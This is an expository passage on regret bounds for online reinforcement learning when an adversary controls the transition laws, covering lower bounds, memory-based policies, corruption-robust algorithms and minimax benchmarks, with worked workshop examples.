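All the main algorithms so far rely on a transition law that stays the same. But outside events can change the transitions as well as the costs. For example, a bad batch of spare parts makes the workshop's repairs less likely to succeed. In this harder version of the problem, the opponent chooses a cost function $c_k$ and a transition law $P_k$ for every episode $k$ before play begins. The learner still competes with the best fixed policy, and both face the same transition law in each episode.

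### Why the earlier methods fail

O-REPS compares the learner with the occupancy measure of the best fixed policy. If the transition law changes, a fixed policy no longer has a single occupancy measure. In the two-day workshop, an owner who always repairs the worn machine has a good machine on day 2 with probability 0.4 in a normal week and perhaps 0.1 in a week with bad parts. The set of possible occupancy measures changes too, and the learner does not know which set applies when it chooses.

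Updating each state separately fails for the same reason. The proof needs the best policy to visit a state with the same probability in every episode. Suppose that in odd episodes every action leads to state $s$, where action $x$ costs 1 and action $y$ costs 0. In even episodes the costs of $x$ and $y$ in $s$ are swapped, but every action leads to a different state, where all actions cost 0. The policy that always chooses $y$ in $s$ has a total cost of 0. Before each odd episode, the past costs of $x$ and $y$ in $s$ add up to the same amount, so a learner that updates all states after every episode chooses each with probability 1/2. Its expected total cost over $K$ episodes is $K/4$.

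Estimating the average of the laws does not help either. Suppose the first law leads from the start to X, from X to G and from Y to B, while the second leads from the start to Y, from Y to G and from X to B. If the opponent uses each law half of the time, the learner always reaches G, but under the average law it would reach G only half of the time. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, identify this mismatch as the reason methods that estimate one central law can have linear regret.

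### Full information: low regret, but no fast algorithm

If the learner sees each transition law and cost function after acting, it can still treat every policy as an expert. In *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013), Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues do this for a process that never restarts. They assume that every policy has mixing time at most $\tau$ under every law the opponent may use. After each step, the learner calculates the cost that each policy in a set $\Pi$ would have incurred at that step if it had been in control from the beginning, and uses that cost to update the policy's weight.

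The learner must also change its policy rarely. If the current policy's expected cost at a step is $c$, the learner keeps the policy with probability $(1-\eta)^{c}$ and otherwise draws a new one in proportion to the weights. The regret is at most

$$(4+2\tau^2)\sqrt{T\ln|\Pi|}+\ln|\Pi|.$$

For all deterministic policies with 20 states, 5 actions, a mixing time of 5 and a million steps, this bound is about 306,000, or 31% of the largest possible total cost. When the transition laws change, the best stationary policy may need to randomise, so the same paper also uses a fine grid to cover randomised policies, which gives regret of order $\tau^2\sqrt{TSA\log(AT)}$.

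Restarts make the mixing assumption unnecessary. In the episodic version, exponential weights over all deterministic policies has regret of order $H\sqrt{SK\log A}$. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026) prove in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* that this is the best possible rate. In their proof, the opponent divides the run into about $S$ blocks of episodes and, in each block, leads the learner to one state where a single choice decides a cost of order $H$. Each block is an experts problem with about $K/S$ episodes, and the regrets add up as in the ring example.

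With 100 states, the opponent's control over the transitions raises the regret by a factor of about 10, ignoring logarithms. Computation is the larger problem, because 100 states with 5 actions each give about $10^{70}$ policies.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use a reduction from learning parities with noise to show that a fast algorithm is unlikely to exist. In each round of that problem, the learner sees $n$ bits $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and predicts another bit $y$. It competes with the best of $2^n$ rules, each of which picks a subset of the positions and predicts 1 if they contain an odd number of ones.

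The reduction turns each round into an episode with two tracks, a and b, and the learner starts on track a. At position $i$ the learner can stay or try to cross, but crossing works only if $x_i=1$. At the end, leaving from track a costs $y$ and leaving from track b costs $1-y$. A policy that tries to cross at the positions in a subset ends on track b exactly when the subset contains an odd number of ones, so its cost is 1 when the corresponding rule predicts wrongly and 0 otherwise. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the subset of positions 1, 2 and 5, the policy crosses at positions 1 and 5 and ends on track a, which corresponds to predicting 0.

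A polynomial-time algorithm with low regret would therefore predict nearly as well as the best of the $2^n$ rules. Cryptographers base encryption schemes on the difficulty of learning noisy parities, and the fastest algorithm that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues cite for this problem takes time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$. They add that an earlier hardness claim, in the 2004 paper that introduced MDP-E, contained an error and has been retracted.

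The reduction requires the opponent to control both the graph and the costs. If the costs come from a fixed distribution, an efficient algorithm exists even when the opponent chooses the graphs. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for an opponent that chooses both but uses only a few different graphs. The algorithm's regret grows in proportion to the number of graphs and to $\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors.

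### Bandit feedback: a combination lock

If the learner sees only its own path and costs, its regret must grow exponentially with the length of an episode, however much computing power it has. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour give a simpler version of their construction.

The opponent fixes a secret sequence of H actions. Each layer has two states, and in every episode a fresh coin toss in each layer decides which one is "good". From the good state, the secret action for that step leads to the good state of the next layer, and any other action leads to the bad one. From the bad state, every action leads to the bad state of the next layer. At the end, the cost is 1 with probability $1/2-\varepsilon$ if the learner played the whole secret sequence and with probability 1/2 otherwise.

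The coin tosses are new in every episode, so the learner cannot tell from the states whether its actions have been right. It can learn this only from the final cost, which depends on the whole sequence. The learner therefore faces a bandit problem with $A^H$ actions, in which regret is at least of order $\sqrt{A^HK}$. The best fixed policy plays the secret action at each step in either state. If the transition law were fixed, the good state in each layer would always be the same, and the learner could find the sequence one action at a time.

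With 5 actions and 10 steps, there are about 9.8 million action sequences. The table shows how the best regret depends on feedback, where $m=S/H$ is the number of states per layer. The shares are for 100 states and a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Costs seen | Transition law seen after the episode | Best regret | Share of the largest total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Yes | $H\sqrt{SK}$ | 1% |
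| Visited pairs | Yes | between $H\sqrt{SAK}$ and $S\sqrt{HAK}$ | 2.2% to 7.1% |
| Visited pairs | No | $\sqrt{mA^HK}$, up to a power of H | about 100% |

The exponential growth comes only from hiding the transition law. A learner that sees all the costs but not this law still has regret of at least order $\sqrt{mA^{H-1}K}$.

Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, reach similar conclusions for Markov games, in which the next state and the cost depend on the actions of both the learner and an opponent. To the learner, a change in the opponent's policy looks like a change in the transition law. They show that regret can be exponential even if the opponent draws its policy for each episode at random from an unknown list of H policies. If the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, regret of order $HS\sqrt{AK}$ is possible, where A counts pairs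 of actions. Even with this information, a polynomial-time algorithm with sublinear regret is unlikely, because it would give an efficient randomised algorithm for every problem in NP.

### Policies that remember

Once the transition law can change, a policy may do better by remembering earlier steps of the episode, because they may show which law is in use. Wang and colleagues give an example with five episodes, in which the opponent uses one law three times and another twice. The two laws lead to different second states but the same third state, where the right action depends on the law. The best policy that looks only at the current state, called a "Markov" policy, fails in two of the five episodes, while a policy that remembers the second state never fails.

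Regret can be large when the learner is compared with policies that use the history of an episode. In an example from Liu, Wang and Jin, there is one state, the opponent tosses a coin at each of H steps, and the learner must guess the last toss. Any learner is wrong half of the time. But with H = 40 and a million episodes, almost every episode has a different sequence of 39 earlier tosses, so some policy that bases its guess on those tosses is right in nearly every episode. The learner's regret is then about 500,000, even if the opponent reveals its policy after each episode.

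Wang and colleagues nevertheless obtain sublinear regret in the long run, against all policies with memory. Let $x^\pi(z)$ be the product of the policy's action probabilities along a path $z$, let $F_k(z)$ be the product of the transition probabilities in episode $k$, and let $L_k(z)$ be the total cost of the path. The expected cost of $\pi$ is

$$\sum_z x^\pi(z)\,F_k(z)\,L_k(z).$$

The vector $x^\pi$ is the same in every episode, so the learner can optimise over these vectors as O-REPS does over occupancy measures. The unknown transition probabilities become part of the cost. The learner estimates $F_k(z)L_k(z)$ by importance weighting, dividing by the known $x^{\pi_k}(z)$.

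The regret follows from two counts. For each sequence of states, the entries of $x^\pi$ add up to 1 over the sequences of actions. With about $m^H$ state sequences, slow learning adds regret of order $m^H/\eta$. For each sequence of actions, the entries of $F_k$ add up to 1 over the sequences of states, so noise adds order $\eta A^HK$. The best learning rate gives

$$\sqrt{(mA)^HK},$$

up to logarithms and powers of H. The paper writes S for $m$ and proves a matching lower bound. With 10 states per layer, 5 actions and 10 steps, the bound becomes sublinear only after about $10^{17}$ episodes.

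### A limited amount of corruption

These lower bounds need an opponent that changes the law completely in every episode. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, measure smaller changes by the total "corruption", the distance of the laws from the best single law:

$$C_P=\min_{P'}\sum_{k=1}^K\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{(s,a)\text{ in layer }h}\|P_k(\cdot\mid s,a)-P'(\cdot\mid s,a)\|_1.$$

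If bad parts lower the chance of a successful repair on Tuesdays from 0.4 to 0.1 in 100 weeks out of 10,000, each of those weeks adds 0.6 to the corruption (0.3 each for the changed chances of success and failure), for a total of 60. The costs may be arbitrary and do not count towards the corruption.

The algorithm of Jin and colleagues extends UOB-REPS with wider confidence ranges. Its upper bounds $u_k(s)$ on visit probabilities hold for the best single transition law but can be too low under the actual one. The resulting error is largest in states that the learner rarely visits, so the learner needs an exploration bonus of about $C_k/u_k(s)$, where $C_k$ is the corruption in episode $k$. Since it does not know $C_k$, it groups the values of $u_k(s)$ by powers of two and gives the largest bonus it could need, $4H/u_k(s)$, on the first $C_P/(2H)$ occasions in each group, and none afterwards.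 The total bonus is then right, even though the bonuses in individual episodes may not be. The bonuses add at most about $2C_P$ to the regret per state and group, and there are only about $\log K$ groups.

The regret is of order $HS\sqrt{AK}+HS^4A\,C_P$, up to logarithms and a term that does not grow with $K$. Another method keeps the rate $\sqrt K+C_P$ when the learner does not know $C_P$. In the five-day workshop, the factor $HS^4A$ is about 66,000, so the second term would be about 3.9 million, which is more than the largest possible total cost of 50,000 over 10,000 weeks.

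### Hostile transitions at a few steps

If the opponent can change the law freely at even one step of every episode, the corruption is of order K, so the bound is linear in K. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour study this case separately, assuming that the law is fixed but unknown at most steps and arbitrary at a fixed set of $\Lambda$ steps, such as the step when a message passes through one vulnerable router.

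They keep a record $c$ of the state, action and next state at each hostile step so far. The "conditioned occupancy measure" $\mu(s,a,c)$ is the probability of reaching $(s,a)$ with record $c$, supposing that the hostile transitions go as recorded. If $\varrho_k(c)$ is the probability that they do so in episode $k$, the ordinary visit probability is

$$q_k(s,a)=\sum_c\mu(s,a,c)\,\varrho_k(c).$$

Only $\varrho_k$ changes between episodes, and the learner again treats it as part of the cost.

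In a three-day version of the two-day workshop, the opponent controls only the first night's transition. The owner repairs the worn machine on day 1 with probability 0.5. A machine that is good on day 2 is still good on day 3 with probability 0.9, and the owner then runs it with probability 0.8. For the record "worn, repair, good", the conditioned probability of running a good machine on day 3 is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36 every week. The actual probability that this record occurs and the owner runs a good machine on day 3 is 0.144 if repairs succeed with probability 0.4, and 0.036 if they succeed with probability 0.1. In both cases, dividing the observed cost by 0.36 gives the right average for $\varrho_k(c)\,c_k(s,a)$.

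Against policies with memory, the regret is of order $H\sqrt{m^{2\Lambda+1}A^{\Lambda+1}K}$, plus the $HS\sqrt{AK}$ of UOB-REPS, so it is exponential in $\Lambda$ but not in $H$. If the hostile steps are consecutive, the exponent of $m$ falls to $\Lambda+2$ in the theorem, although the abstract gives $\Lambda+1$, and against Markov policies it falls to 3. In the Markov case, the learner picks one plan for the whole hostile stretch and records only the plan and the states at either end. With 10 steps, two of them hostile and consecutive, 100 states, 5 actions and a million episodes, the main term is 112% of the largest possible total cost against policies with memory and 35% against Markov policies, but no efficient algorithm is known for the Markov case. If the learner does not know which steps are hostile, it can run one copy of the algorithm for each possible set of hostile steps and choose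 among the copies with Exp3, which adds regret of order $K^{2/3}$.

### Competing with the value of the game

Another approach is to choose an easier benchmark. In a Markov game where the opponent tries to raise the learner's cost, the minimax value is the lowest expected cost the learner can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Tian and colleagues measure regret against this value and prove a bound that grows as $K^{2/3}$ and polynomially in H, even though the learner never sees the opponent's actions.

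This is a modest goal when the opponent is weak. Liu, Wang and Jin consider rock-paper-scissors against someone who plays rock in the first half of the games and paper in the second half. Random play achieves the minimax value, but always playing paper would win the first half and draw the second.

*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) introduces a stricter benchmark, "empirical Nash-value regret", which equals ordinary regret if the opponent never changes its policy. The paper's regret bound grows from order $\sqrt K$ to order $K^{2/3}$ as the opponent's policy varies more. In November 2026, Liu, Luo and colleagues proved a bound of order $\sqrt K$ on the same benchmark against every opponent, with only polynomial dependence on H and the number of states (*Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*).
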